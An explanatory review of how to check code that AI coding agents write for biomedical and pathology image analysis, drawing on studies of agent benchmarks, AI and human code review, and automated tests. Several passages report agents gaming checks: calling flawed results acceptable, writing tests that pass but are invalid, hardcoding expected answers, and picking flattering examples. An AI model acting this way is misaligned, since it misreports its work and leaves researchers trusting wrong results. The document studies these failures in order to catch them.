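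*Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization* describes agents that beat experts at part of the job, writing the code that prepares images for an existing model and cleans up its output. The agents did this for three models: Polaris, which finds spots in images of cells; Cellpose, which outlines cells; and MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images. After each attempt, a program scored the output against the ground truth, and the agents used the score to improve their code.

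On Cellpose, the agents' code had an average precision of 0.411 over four random splits of the data, compared with 0.408 for the experts' code. The gap is small, but the agents' code scored higher on every split. On X-rays, which the team had held back until the end, MedSAM scored 0.880 with the agents' code and 0.750 with the experts'. Cellpose's developers had worked on their preparation step for three years, while one run of the agents took an average of 80 minutes. The X-ray comparison favors the agents, though, because they tuned their code to one kind of image, while the experts had written MedSAM's code for several.

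Tuning against a score also produces false winners. Agents wrote 1,200 functions for Cellpose, and about 3.3% beat the experts on the images used for tuning. About a fifth of those failed to beat the experts on new images. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) addresses the same problem in economic forecasting by logging every method the agent tries and testing the winner on data that the search never used.

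Agents can also do very well on tissue images when someone supplies the measure for scoring their work. The agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.998 in a public contest on detecting cancer in tissue, beating 99.3% of the leaderboard. In a contest on predicting how a lung disease would progress, they beat only 14%. *ReX-MLE* (2025) tested three older agents on medical imaging challenges and found that they did not know enough to judge which methods suited the data, even when good methods were freely available.

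All of these systems depended on expert work that people had finished before the agent started.

| System | What people supplied | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| TIAgent | A catalogue of operations and models, and the settings each accepts | Which operations to use, in what order and with what settings |
| CellDX AI Autopilot | Tiles, features, four training strategies and written rules | How to split the cases and tune the training |
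| PathLab | Modules for preparing data, training, evaluation and interpretation | How to combine the modules for a request |
| Brieflow-auto | The pipeline, permitted settings, quality thresholds and remedies for known failures | Settings within the permitted ranges |
| Agents for Polaris, Cellpose and MedSAM | The trained model, images with known answers and a scoring program | The code before and after the model |

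A laboratory with a standard question can therefore rely on outside experts' earlier work. If it wants to measure a new biomarker, or its files differ from those the developers tested, that work may not cover its case. It then needs another way to check whether the agent's result is right.

### Agents checking their own work

The simplest check is to ask the agent whether it has succeeded. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight accounts from people who used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly in biology. OpenAI staff coordinated the report, and most contributors were enthusiastic about agents. Even so, contributors on seven of the eight projects found that an agent's own assessment was not reliable evidence that the work was complete.

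One contributor, Philip Ewels, used an agent to combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into a program called RustQC. The agent nearly always detected small differences between its numbers and those of the original tools, but it tended to report them as acceptable. Another contributor, James Ferguson, used an agent to extend a plotting library for Kaplan–Meier curves and other figures. The agent would report that a plot looked correct when the labels overlapped or an axis was wrong, so Ferguson inspects more than 900 test plots by eye. ToolMaker, a pathology agent, has the same weakness, since it tends to accept any plausible list of numbers.

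Running the code is a better check than asking for an opinion. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave language models 40 statistical tasks in three programming languages. In a two-model version of the study, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, success rose from 79% when the models only wrote the code to 97% when they could also run and revise it. With six models, it rose from 84% to 97%.

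Most of this gain came from removing failures that a user would have noticed anyway. In the six-model version, agents removed almost all the failures in which the code crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it returned a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent. Singh and colleagues report that in the two-model version, all the remaining failures were silent.

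A rough calculation suggests that letting the agents run code made clean-looking results more reliable. If all their remaining failures (3% of tasks) were silent, and silent failures had been twice as common when they couldn't run code, then about 6 of the original 16 failures per 100 tasks were silent. A result that looked fine was therefore wrong about 7% of the time without the ability to run code (6 of 90) and 3% of the time with it. But the tasks were self-contained and had known answers, and a pathology pipeline has many more places where something can go wrong.

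An agent can also write tests for its code, but a misunderstanding that causes errors in the code is likely to cause errors in the tests too. Ferguson ran into this problem while building svb, a library that compresses data from DNA sequencers. According to Li and colleagues, the agent repeatedly replaced the method he had specified with simpler, incorrect ones, and wrote tests that "passed" but were not valid. Ferguson caught the errors by reading the code after every round.

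In pathology, for example, an agent might assume a scale of 0.5 microns per pixel for a slide scanned at 0.25, then use the same wrong scale to calculate the expected lymphocyte density in its test. The code would pass the test, although the true density is four times the calculated value.

Agents also sometimes game checks they can see, for example by writing an expected answer straight into the code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler and colleagues therefore audited their agents' output for values that had not actually been computed.

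### Checks that use an outside answer

One project in the field report needed almost no human help after the first prompt. The agent had to speed up HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing data, without changing a byte of its output. It built its own tests, compared the old and new outputs, and cut the running time by 31%. Nobody had to judge whether the new output was scientifically right, because it only had to match the old one.

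Ewels never read RustQC's code line by line either. He compared its output with that of the original tools on real data from several organisms. The first version took days, and removing the remaining differences in output took another month, partly because many of them appeared only in large datasets. His experience is good evidence that an expert doesn't always have to read the code. Comparing results can be enough when every output has a trustworthy reference value. In pathology, an agent that rewrites the preparation step for UNI could check that UNI produces the same features as it does with the original code.

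Comparing outputs, however, can reveal errors only in the properties compared. Ferguson and others used agents to rewrite STAR, a program that matches RNA fragments to the genome. On 10,000 test fragments, the new version agreed with the old one more than 99.8% of the time on the five properties they checked. Trials in a complete workflow then exposed errors in other properties, including an offset that doubled the reported average data quality. The agents had also repeatedly written "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", the reverse of the mistake that removed 184 eyes from the eye study. The agents' mistake seldom affected the output, so comparing outputs was a poor way to find it.

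Summary figures can look right even when the method behind them is faulty. When agents added new estimation methods to bayesm, a statistics package, the first results looked plausible in aggregate. Further tests, including some on simulated data with known answers, revealed defects that the contributors had to correct. Similarly, a pathology pipeline could reproduce the average lymphocyte density from a published study and still assign the densities to the wrong patients.

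Sometimes the check itself is wrong. HelixForge, another program in the field report, inserts known mutations into real DNA data. An early audit of its output raised a false alarm because of how the audit sampled the data, and the agents changed the program even though it had been working correctly. A pathology agent could make the same mistake if a check on tissue area assumed one scanner's scale. Slides from a second scanner would fail the check, and the agent might loosen its tissue threshold until they passed.

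In every project except HI.SIM, people put much of their effort into building these checks and working out what a failed check meant. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026) tested four models on three fisheries tasks, with ten attempts each, and came to the compatible conclusion that the agents were useful only to people who knew how to use them well.

### Repeated runs and independent rewrites

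If a laboratory has no outside answer to check against, it can run the agent several times and accept the result most runs agree on. Suppose each of three runs has a 20% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that at least two runs are wrong is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. If the runs always make the same errors, the chance stays at 20%.

The truth probably lies in between. The middle row of the next table assumes that every run fails on the same 10% of analyses and that the other errors are independent.

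| How errors occur | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | close to 0% |
| Half shared, half independent | 20% | 13.1% | 11.0% | close to 10% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

More runs can't push the error rate below the share of analyses on which every run fails. The table overstates the risk from independent errors, because two wrong runs will often give different numbers, and someone will investigate when all three results disagree. Shared errors are riskier in practice than the table indicates, because identical results, such as the repeated count of 5,794 eyes, look like confirmation.

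Using a different model for each run should reduce the overlap, but the twelve wrong p-values in TM-Bench's biomarker task show that it won't always help.

An independent rewrite is a stricter test. A second agent receives the data and a written description of the method, but not the first agent's code, so it can't copy a mistake in the code. Kohler and colleagues tried this with the published results of 48 social science papers. The best agent's estimates had the right sign 91% of the time and fell inside the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time.

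These numbers make a rewrite a useful but noisy check for errors. People had already confirmed that the 48 papers were reproducible, yet up to a fifth of the agent's estimates fell outside the original confidence interval. Each time this happens, someone has to determine which version is right. Agreement between the versions doesn't rule out errors either. An estimate with a small error can still fall within the confidence interval, and two programs that follow the same faulty description will agree. For example, if the description of a HER2 analysis doesn't exclude precursor lesions, both programs will include them.

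### A second model as reviewer

Having another model review the code takes less computing than a rewrite. The maintainers of MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system can detect, had failed several times to move it to newer software. In early 2026, they had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, take turns writing and reviewing the code. They report in the paper by Li and colleagues that the agents caught different errors and that the pair made progress where one agent alone had stalled. But some reviews led the writing agent to add unnecessary code, which introduced new errors. Getting the new version's predictions to match the old version's took "a great deal of questioning" by a human and a comparison of the two on 315 test cases.

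Singh and colleagues turned their World Bank team's checklists for human code review into instructions for an agent, with more than 60 checks. They tested the agent on a small artificial package with three planted errors, and it flagged all three. One error was a command that joins two tables even when their identifiers are not unique, which can match records wrongly without stopping the program. A pathology study that joined slides to patients this way could link patients to the wrong outcomes. *scicode-lint* (2026) is narrower and searches scientific Python code for methodological bugs using patterns that a language model generated.

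Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of code for computer chips. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by language models, and each faulty design had a correct counterpart. The models rarely missed a bug, but they routinely rejected correct code. Testing them on artificial bugs made them look safer than they were, and some of their correct verdicts rested on false claims about the code. Having the models reason before giving a verdict, instead of after, prevented much of the wrongful rejection.

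Such a reviewer could still save experts a lot of time. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 100 pipelines are wrong, and the reviewer flags 95% of the wrong ones and 40% of the correct ones. It flags 19 wrong pipelines and 32 correct ones, so an expert would review 51 instead of 100. Of the 49 that pass, only one is wrong. The benefit depends on the reviewer missing few errors. If it flagged only half of the wrong pipelines, 10 of the 58 that passed would be wrong, which is hardly better than the 20 in 100 without a reviewer.

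It is uncertain whether AI reviewers miss few errors in scientific code, because research questions often lack the precise specifications that chip designs have. During the development of *spectroxide* (2026), a program for calculating distortions in the light left over from the early universe, AI agents reviewed the code with instructions to find faults. Both the agent that wrote the code and the reviewers missed a wrong formula in a cooling term because it looked reasonable. Later, a referee ran a separate AI review of the published code and found two real defects that the earlier reviews had missed. A fresh reviewer can therefore help, but a review that finds no errors doesn't prove that none remain.

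Reviewing how an analysis was done is also different from checking its result. In BIABench, the process scores that Pan and colleagues collected were barely related to whether results were right. The World Bank team's reviewer reads only code and documentation, without running the code or opening the data, so it would have found nothing wrong with the ordinary loading command that shifted every column in Płoński's diabetes table. A reviewer with access to the data might have spotted a value of 148 for pregnancies, but it would have a harder time with unusual outcome codes like those in the stomach study. If no document explains such codes, the only way to learn what they mean is to ask the people who made the file.

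## What does expert review catch, and what does it miss?

An expert can ask a hospital what the 0 in its outcome column means, and has the experience to suspect that the answer matters. Expert review is therefore the natural safeguard against errors that automatic checks miss. But experts miss errors too. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams of researchers searched published analysis code for mistakes, and even the teams that worked without AI missed most of the errors the organisers already knew about.

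### What each expert can see

Suppose an agent has measured lymphocyte density in several hundred breast tumours and related it to survival. For each slide, its program saved an overlay, a copy of the image with an outline around every nucleus the program found. A pathologist can see there where one outline encloses two touching nuclei, where the program counted small, dark tumour cells as lymphocytes, and where the area it labelled as stroma includes a precursor lesion.

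The same overlay would look normal if the program had used the wrong normalisation constants for a foundation model. Viewing software draws on the original image, not on the distorted values the model received, and nobody can judge a list of 1,024 features by eye. The overlay would also look normal if the scale were wrong, because programs place outlines in pixels and use the microns per pixel only later, to calculate cells per unit area. A scale bar drawn from the same microns-per-pixel value would help, because a lymphocyte's nucleus is roughly 7 microns wide and would measure 14 if that value were double what it should be.

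A computational pathologist would compare the constants with the model's documentation and check that the code converts coordinates between slide levels. They are less able to judge whether a small, dark cell is a lymphocyte or whether a lesion is invasive.

A biostatistician usually works from a table of patients. They would notice at once if reversed labels produced 946 deaths among 1,098 breast cancer patients, or if one patient had three rows or appeared in both the training and test sets. Biostatisticians found reversed labels in the genomic predictors from Duke University. But if one hospital's densities are four times too low, each value may still be plausible. The biostatistician could detect that error without opening an image by testing whether density predicts survival within each hospital separately. If the association came only from the difference in scale, it would disappear.

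None of these experts will notice that the program skipped a slide unless somebody compares the number of slides that went in with the number that came out. AI reviewers also overlook missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Seven of them were missed by every AI system in the test, and all seven were deletions of information.

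### Plan, code, images and numbers

The same expert will find different errors in different parts of the work.

| What the expert reads | Errors they can find | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A measurement that includes precursor lesions, a survival model with too few deaths | Code that departs from the plan |
| The code | Wrong constants, a split by slide, a missing multiplication | Surprises in the data, such as an extra comma or reversed codes |
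| Intermediate images | Merged nuclei, tiles of bare glass, tissue the program missed | Wrong constants, wrong scale, failures on slides nobody opened |
| The final numbers | Impossible values, missing patients | Any wrong value that is plausible |

Approving a plan takes the least time but guarantees little, because the agent may not follow the plan. This happened with the injection counts in the eye study by Wu and colleagues.

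Reading the code carefully can reveal such a departure. Singh and colleagues give the example of a comment that describes standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) as allowing for similarities between people in the same village, when the code doesn't allow for them. They note that errors like this look fine on a quick read. In a pathology pipeline, the comment might be "split by patient" above a line that splits by slide.

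Pathologists can't open every image in a large study, so they check a sample. If a program fails on 5% of slides, a pathologist who opens 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on 1%, the chance is only 18%. These figures assume that the pathologist chooses the slides. If the agent picks the examples for its report, they may all be slides on which the program worked.

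Journal reviewers often see little beyond the text and the final numbers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One paper described 1,000 random repeats of a test, but an AI reviewer read the code and found that it ran 68 fixed splits of the data, one for each brain region. In another case, an expert praised an AI reviewer for checking the code and catching a problem that the human reviewers had missed.

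*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists similar errors found in statistical analyses that human reviewers had already assessed. In some, the code loaded the data in reverse order or silently dropped observations, and in others it fitted a model to simulated data instead of the real data. The human reviewers may not have opened the code, so these cases are weak evidence about what they would have found in it.

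### Correcting intermediate results

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, present TissueLab, a pathology system in which a language model plans the workflow and specialised models outline and classify the tissue. TissueLab stores each intermediate result in a file that experts can view and edit. When a pathologist corrects the labels of some cells, the system uses the corrections to train a small classifier on top of its cell model and shows the new result within about ten seconds.

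The team tested this on one colon cancer slide and one prostate cancer slide. The correct label for each cell came from a separate measurement of gene activity in the same tissue, so the score did not depend on the pathologist's opinion. On the colon slide, accuracy at identifying tumour cells rose from near zero to 82.1% after five minutes of corrections and 94.9% after 30. On the prostate slide, where the task was to measure the ratio of tumour cells to normal duct cells, accuracy rose from 3.9% to above 90% in two minutes and eventually reached 99.8%.

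These are large gains for a few minutes of work, but each comes from one slide. The corrections seem to have been made on the same slide used for scoring, so the test measured how fast an expert can fit a classifier to one piece of tissue. The next patient's slide may need new corrections. The low starting points also exaggerate the benefit. On the prostate slide, the ratio barely improved until the pathologist had labelled the relevant cell types.

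A second experiment shows where looking at images helps and where it doesn't. TissueLab measured how deeply 105 colon tumours had grown into the surrounding tissue. Its program found the shortest distance from each point on the tumour's edge to the surface layer, then multiplied the largest of these distances by the pixel size. The results had a correlation of 0.843 with pathologists' measurements and were wrong by 2.0 millimetres on average.

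Because the program keeps only the largest distance, one stray fragment misclassified as tumour can determine the result. A pathologist who sees the measured line on the slide would notice that it ends in the wrong place. But a wrong pixel size would leave the line in the right place and still make the depth in millimetres wrong.

### How many errors reviewers find

Brodeur and colleagues provide the best measurement of how well people check analysis code. In 2024 they held seven events at which 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further tests. The organisers had already found real errors in these papers but had not made them public. These included faulty merges of datasets, wrongly defined variables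 and code that did not match the paper, all of which could occur in a pathology study.

The organisers randomly assigned teams to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as they liked, or to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the claim being tested. The last row of the table is an estimate based on the published overall average and the differences between groups.

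| | Without AI | With ChatGPT's help | Through ChatGPT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed | about 78% | about 82% | about 93% |

Nearly all the teams without AI could reproduce the published numbers, but they missed almost four-fifths of the known errors in the code behind those numbers.

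Suppose that 20 of 100 pipelines each contain one error and that a reviewer finds 22% of the errors. After review and repair, about 16 of the 100 pipelines would still be wrong. If reviewers missed errors independently, it would take seven of them to find four-fifths of the errors. In reality it would take more, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to find are usually hard for others too.

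A specialist who reviews a pipeline in their own field, with no other task that day, could do much better than the teams in the experiment. Those teams had an unfamiliar paper and two other tasks, and they were promised authorship regardless of how well they did. But they knew that finding errors was part of the job, while a colleague who skims a pipeline before a deadline may expect to find none.

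The scores for teams that worked only through ChatGPT are out of date, because today's models are far stronger than those of 2024. The drop from 1.70 to 0.74 major errors found when people had ChatGPT's help may persist with newer models, since it could reflect how people behave with an assistant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some participants may have shifted responsibility to the AI. The problem for the teams with ChatGPT's help was missing real errors, since they raised no more false alarms than the others.

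People wrote all of this code, and code from agents may be harder to review. In earlier tests by the World Bank team, agents scored 77% to 81% on the assessment the team uses to hire research assistants, but Singh and colleagues report that the agents' code was complex and the reasons for its analytical decisions were unclear.

### Experts who see the AI's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

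The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

Some genetic tests need tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so the team also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one.

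The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right, so experts must have given up correct answers more than 7% of the time when the AI was wrong. But some experts might have changed their minds without any AI, since people's estimates vary from day to day and no group repeated the task unaided.

These switches were equally common with and without a countdown, with 19 in each condition, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. Their mean error was 28 percentage points with a countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, part of that difference may be chance.

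On average, the experts moved about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's. A pathologist who first said 20% and then saw 40% would tend to answer about 30%, crossing the 25% line. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is as accurate as the expert, but the experts also moved towards it when it was wrong. More experienced experts moved less. Experts who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers moved more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how independently they checked.

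This experiment tested how experts read an AI's outputs. None of them read any code, so the 7% doesn't directly measure how often a reviewer would accept a faulty program. It does apply to someone who sees a density of 305 cells per square millimetre in an agent's report and then looks at the slide to judge whether that is about right.

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists read the slide independently before they see the AI's result. It also recommends overlays they can switch off, honest displays of uncertainty and a record of each time they overrule the AI. Forming an independent judgment first would also help a biostatistician, who could write down the expected numbers of patients and deaths before opening the agent's table.

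### How often people's own code fails

If experts overlook so much, a lot of published research must rest on faulty code written by people. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 biomedical publications. A Jupyter notebook is a file that holds code, its output and notes together, and many researchers publish one alongside a paper. Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun the notebooks that were written in Python and listed the software they needed.

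They could install that software for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 (12%) ran without an error. The results matched the original in 879 and differed in 324. An earlier study of public notebooks, cited in *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, found that 24% ran and 4% gave the same results.

Most of these failures produced error messages and came from missing or poorly documented software, so the code may have been correct when its authors ran it. The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results, 27% of those that ran, are closer to silent errors. But the differences could come from random numbers or a newer version of a library, and the original results could be the correct ones.

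Economics journals and institutions that check code before publication also find many problems. According to Singh and colleagues, only one in five packages the World Bank checks reproduces its results as submitted. At the American Economic Association, 31 of 404 conditionally accepted papers needed no changes to their code and data packages. Singh and colleagues also cite an audit that is a better guide to wrong results. It found substantive coding errors in 24% of the economics and political science articles it examined.

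No equally good figure exists for agents. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions when Claude wrote code for one project and found that it introduced an error on 15 of them. Four of those errors were in the code itself, and the other eleven were in the tests or came from failing to update them. All 15 were fixed before the code entered the project's permanent record. Programmers also fix mistakes before they save a version, but existing studies can't detect those mistakes, so nobody knows whether 15 in 105 is better or worse than a person's rate.

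### Do agents face a stricter standard than people?

Someone who wants to use an agent could fairly object that code written by people often isn't held to the same standard. About a quarter of the audited articles had serious coding errors, and Samuel and Mietchen note that peer review often does not properly cover the notebooks behind a paper. Laboratories have long relied on code that one doctoral student wrote and nobody else read. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than that student, demanding expert review only for the agent would delay good research while letting the student's worse code through.

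The same standard should apply to agents and people. But an agent can do more harm than a person with the same error rate, partly because it produces much more. Suppose a research group used to run ten analyses a year, 24% of them wrong, and an agent lets it run 100, 12% of them wrong. The share of wrong results has halved, but their number has risen from about two to twelve. That might be worthwhile if the group published everything. If it publishes only the most striking results, errors that make results look striking, such as data leakage, will be over-represented.

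Speed also removes the checking that people do without planning to. An engineer who spends two days on a pipeline opens slides, prints tables and notices odd values along the way, and can later explain why the code leaves out certain patients. When an agent finishes the same pipeline in an hour, nobody may have looked at the data.

An agent can also repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a small example from code review. In five separate runs, an AI reviewer checked a function that uses the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known points. Each time, it flagged something else and judged the function correct.

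Using different models would reduce this risk. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together found 93. Models therefore miss different errors often enough for combining them to help, at least when they review psychology papers. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when several systems review the same work.

These replies justify reviewing agents' code and reviewing more human-written code than anyone does now. They are weakest for a single exploratory analysis that the researcher would otherwise have written alone, because in that case using an agent doesn't increase the amount of code or repeat the same bug at a second hospital.

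### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Checking code already costs far more than generating it. Brodeur and colleagues cite estimates that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 at the American Economic Association. ToolMaker's tools cost less than a dollar each. A tool is much smaller than a study, but the gap is wide enough that a laboratory could easily afford to generate more code than it can afford to check. Reviewers also need time. When the World Bank team organised reviews among colleagues, about 15 people took part each quarter, and difficulty finding time limited the scheme.

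In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

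The company coped by moving much of the review to AI. The share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical human reviewer wrote about as many comments as before but approved twice as many changes without comment.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is evidence that lighter human review can be acceptable. But a software company's customers complain when a feature breaks, while a research group gets no such warning when a lymphocyte density is four times too low. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss some defects.

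A pathology laboratory would reach the same limit sooner, because it needs several kinds of reviewer and may have only one of each. If a biostatistician has six hours a week for reviews and a careful review takes three, the laboratory can check two analyses a week. An agent could produce that many in a morning. Any further analyses have to wait, go ahead unchecked, or get a quick look that later readers may mistake for a review. He and his colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

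## What checks would make the output fit for research?

If a laboratory's experts can carefully review only two analyses a week, they could spend part of that time designing tests that a computer can rerun on every new program, and the rest on questions that change from study to study.

Suppose an agent has written a pipeline for 600 slides from 400 breast cancer patients at two hospitals. Eighty of the patients died within five years, and the hospitals followed the rest for at least that long. The program marks the stroma on each slide, outlines the nuclei and calculates the density of lymphocytes in the stroma by dividing their number by its area. It then averages the density across each patient's slides and fits a Cox model to test whether it predicts survival. It also trains a small classifier on 280 of the patients to predict death within five years, using the density and 50 other measurements,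 such as the size and spacing of nuclei. The other 120 patients form the test set.

### Make the program stop when something is wrong

*Writing scientific code using agents*, a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre, warns that agents tend to write code that falls back on a default when something goes wrong. That suits a web server, which should never go down, but a scientific program should stop at once. The guide therefore gives the agent a standing instruction to write no silent fallbacks. If a required model is missing, for example, the program must raise an error instead of loading whichever model it finds first. Under the same rule, the lymphocyte pipeline would stop at a slide with no recorded scale instead of assuming a default of 0.5 microns per pixel.

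The guide also recommends listing facts that must be true of the data, called invariants, and having the program check them on every run. In the example, 600 slides must produce 600 densities, the survival table has 400 rows, and 80 patients died within five years. A check like this would have stopped the BIABench run that counted 1,609 nuclei and delivered 266. Someone has to take the expected numbers from the hospitals' records, because numbers from the agent's own table would match that table even if it were wrong.

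### Reference values on fixed tiles

The laboratory next chooses perhaps 50 tiles and stores the correct output for each. The set should include tiles from both hospitals' scanners and cover crowded stroma, empty stroma, bare glass and a precursor lesion. A pathologist counts the lymphocytes by hand, and a computational pathologist works out the correct values for the intermediate steps. If these values came from the agent's program, the test could show only whether the program had since changed.

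Checking intermediate steps makes errors easier to find. If the pipeline uses UNI to recognise stroma, a red value of 200 must become 1.31 after normalisation. A program that uses the Inception constants returns 0.57 and fails the test immediately, whereas the error might change the final survival result too little for anyone to notice. Each test must compare the output with the stored value. Otherwise it runs the code without checking the answer, a weakness that *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examines in tests written by agents.

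The comparison needs a tolerance because different processors round numbers differently. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a pipeline that ran on two models of graphics processor with the same software and settings. Every set of feature vectors differed between the two models, and so did 34 of 776 final labels. Eleven days later, a second machine with the same processor model as the first reproduced its results exactly.

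Numerical precision, meaning how many digits the computer keeps, also affects the output. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), text models returned identical vectors in five repeated runs with the same settings, but the vectors changed whenever the precision did. An agent that switches to lower precision to save time will therefore change every feature slightly.

A laboratory can set the tolerance by running code it already trusts on each type of processor it uses. Suppose the features differ by at most 0.001 between processors, and deliberately using the wrong constants changes them by 0.2. A tolerance of 0.005 would then accept the rounding differences and catch the error. The laboratory should choose the tolerance before testing the agent's code, because afterwards it is tempting to widen it until the code passes. Contributors to the field report by Li and colleagues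 set theirs in advance when they did not expect exact equality.

Training is much less repeatable than applying a finished model. *The NCI Imaging Data Commons as a platform for reproducible research* (2023) repeated two experiments on tissue slides and found that the AUC varied by up to 0.045 when the runs included training, but by no more than 0.001 when they only applied the trained model to other slides. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a study of a protein model, reports a more extreme case in which the same training run ended with a test value of −0.064 on one type of processor and 0.623 on another. Repeats on each type agreed exactly, so repeating the run on one machine would not have revealed the problem.

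A tolerance of 0.045 on the final AUC would be too loose to catch many errors. The AUCs of the faulty and corrected breast pipelines from Hernandez and colleagues differed by at most 0.01 on their main dataset. Reference values therefore work best for steps that involve no training. The trained classifier needs several runs, with the variation between them reported.

### Tests of known relations

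Nobody knows the correct lymphocyte density of most slides, but metamorphic testing can still check a program that measures it, because people know how the density should respond to certain changes. The tester runs the program on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs it again and checks whether the two outputs have the expected relation. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) proposed the method for biological software, where correct outputs are often hard to determine. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* later applied it to three popular programs that match DNA fragments to a genome.

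The table lists some relations for the lymphocyte pipeline.

| Change to the input | What should happen | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a tile by 90 degrees | The count stays nearly the same | Rows and columns swapped when placing nuclei on the stroma map |
| Save a slide at half the resolution and double its recorded microns per pixel | The density stays roughly the same | A fixed scale in the code |
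| Add a wide border of bare glass | The density stays the same | Glass included in the area |
| Sort the clinical table differently | All results stay the same | Patients matched by row order |
| Add a second copy of a patient's only slide | The number of patients stays the same | One row per slide instead of per patient |
| Mark ten living patients as dead at last contact | Estimated survival falls | Last contact already counted as death |

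Rotating an image can slightly change the nucleus count because networks that outline nuclei don't process a rotated image exactly like the original. A scale error produces a much larger change, since code that assumes a fixed scale would report about four times the density for the half-resolution copy.

Shuffling the outcomes tests the classifier. If a program randomly reassigns the patients' outcomes and then runs the whole analysis again, there is nothing left to predict, so the AUC should be near 0.5. How near depends on the number of patients. With 24 deaths among the 120 test patients, the standard deviation of a shuffled AUC is

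√((24 + 96 + 1) / (12 × 24 × 96)) ≈ 0.066

A single shuffle could easily give any value from 0.37 to 0.63, so one result of 0.58 doesn't suggest leakage. The average of 100 shuffles should fall within about 0.013 of 0.5, so an average of 0.58 would be strong evidence of leakage.

The program has to shuffle the outcomes before any step that uses them. Suppose the code uses all 400 patients to pick the five most predictive of its 51 measurements before setting the test patients aside. If the outcomes are already shuffled, the code will pick measurements that fit them by chance, even in the test patients, and the average AUC will stay above 0.5. If the shuffle comes after this step, the AUC won't reveal the leak. The program should also shuffle by patient, not by slide. When a patient has one slide in the training set and another in the test set, a flexible model can exploit their similarity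 only if both slides keep the same outcome, so shuffling by slide can hide this leak.

Shuffling outcomes across all patients cannot reveal a hospital effect because it breaks the link between hospital and death. Shuffling them only within each hospital keeps that link. Suppose two hospitals each treated 200 patients, and 20 died within five years at one and 60 at the other. A model that could only tell the hospitals apart would have an AUC of about 0.66, both before and after a shuffle within hospitals. If the AUC on the unshuffled data is 0.70, most of the model's apparent skill may come from recognising the hospital.

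The patient-level split also needs a direct check, since the shuffle may not expose an overlap if the model is too simple. A few lines of code can compare the patient identifiers in the training and test sets and stop if any appears in both. This check will miss a patient who has a different identifier at each hospital. Comparing the image files can find duplicate slides under different names, but only the hospitals can confirm that two records belong to the same person.

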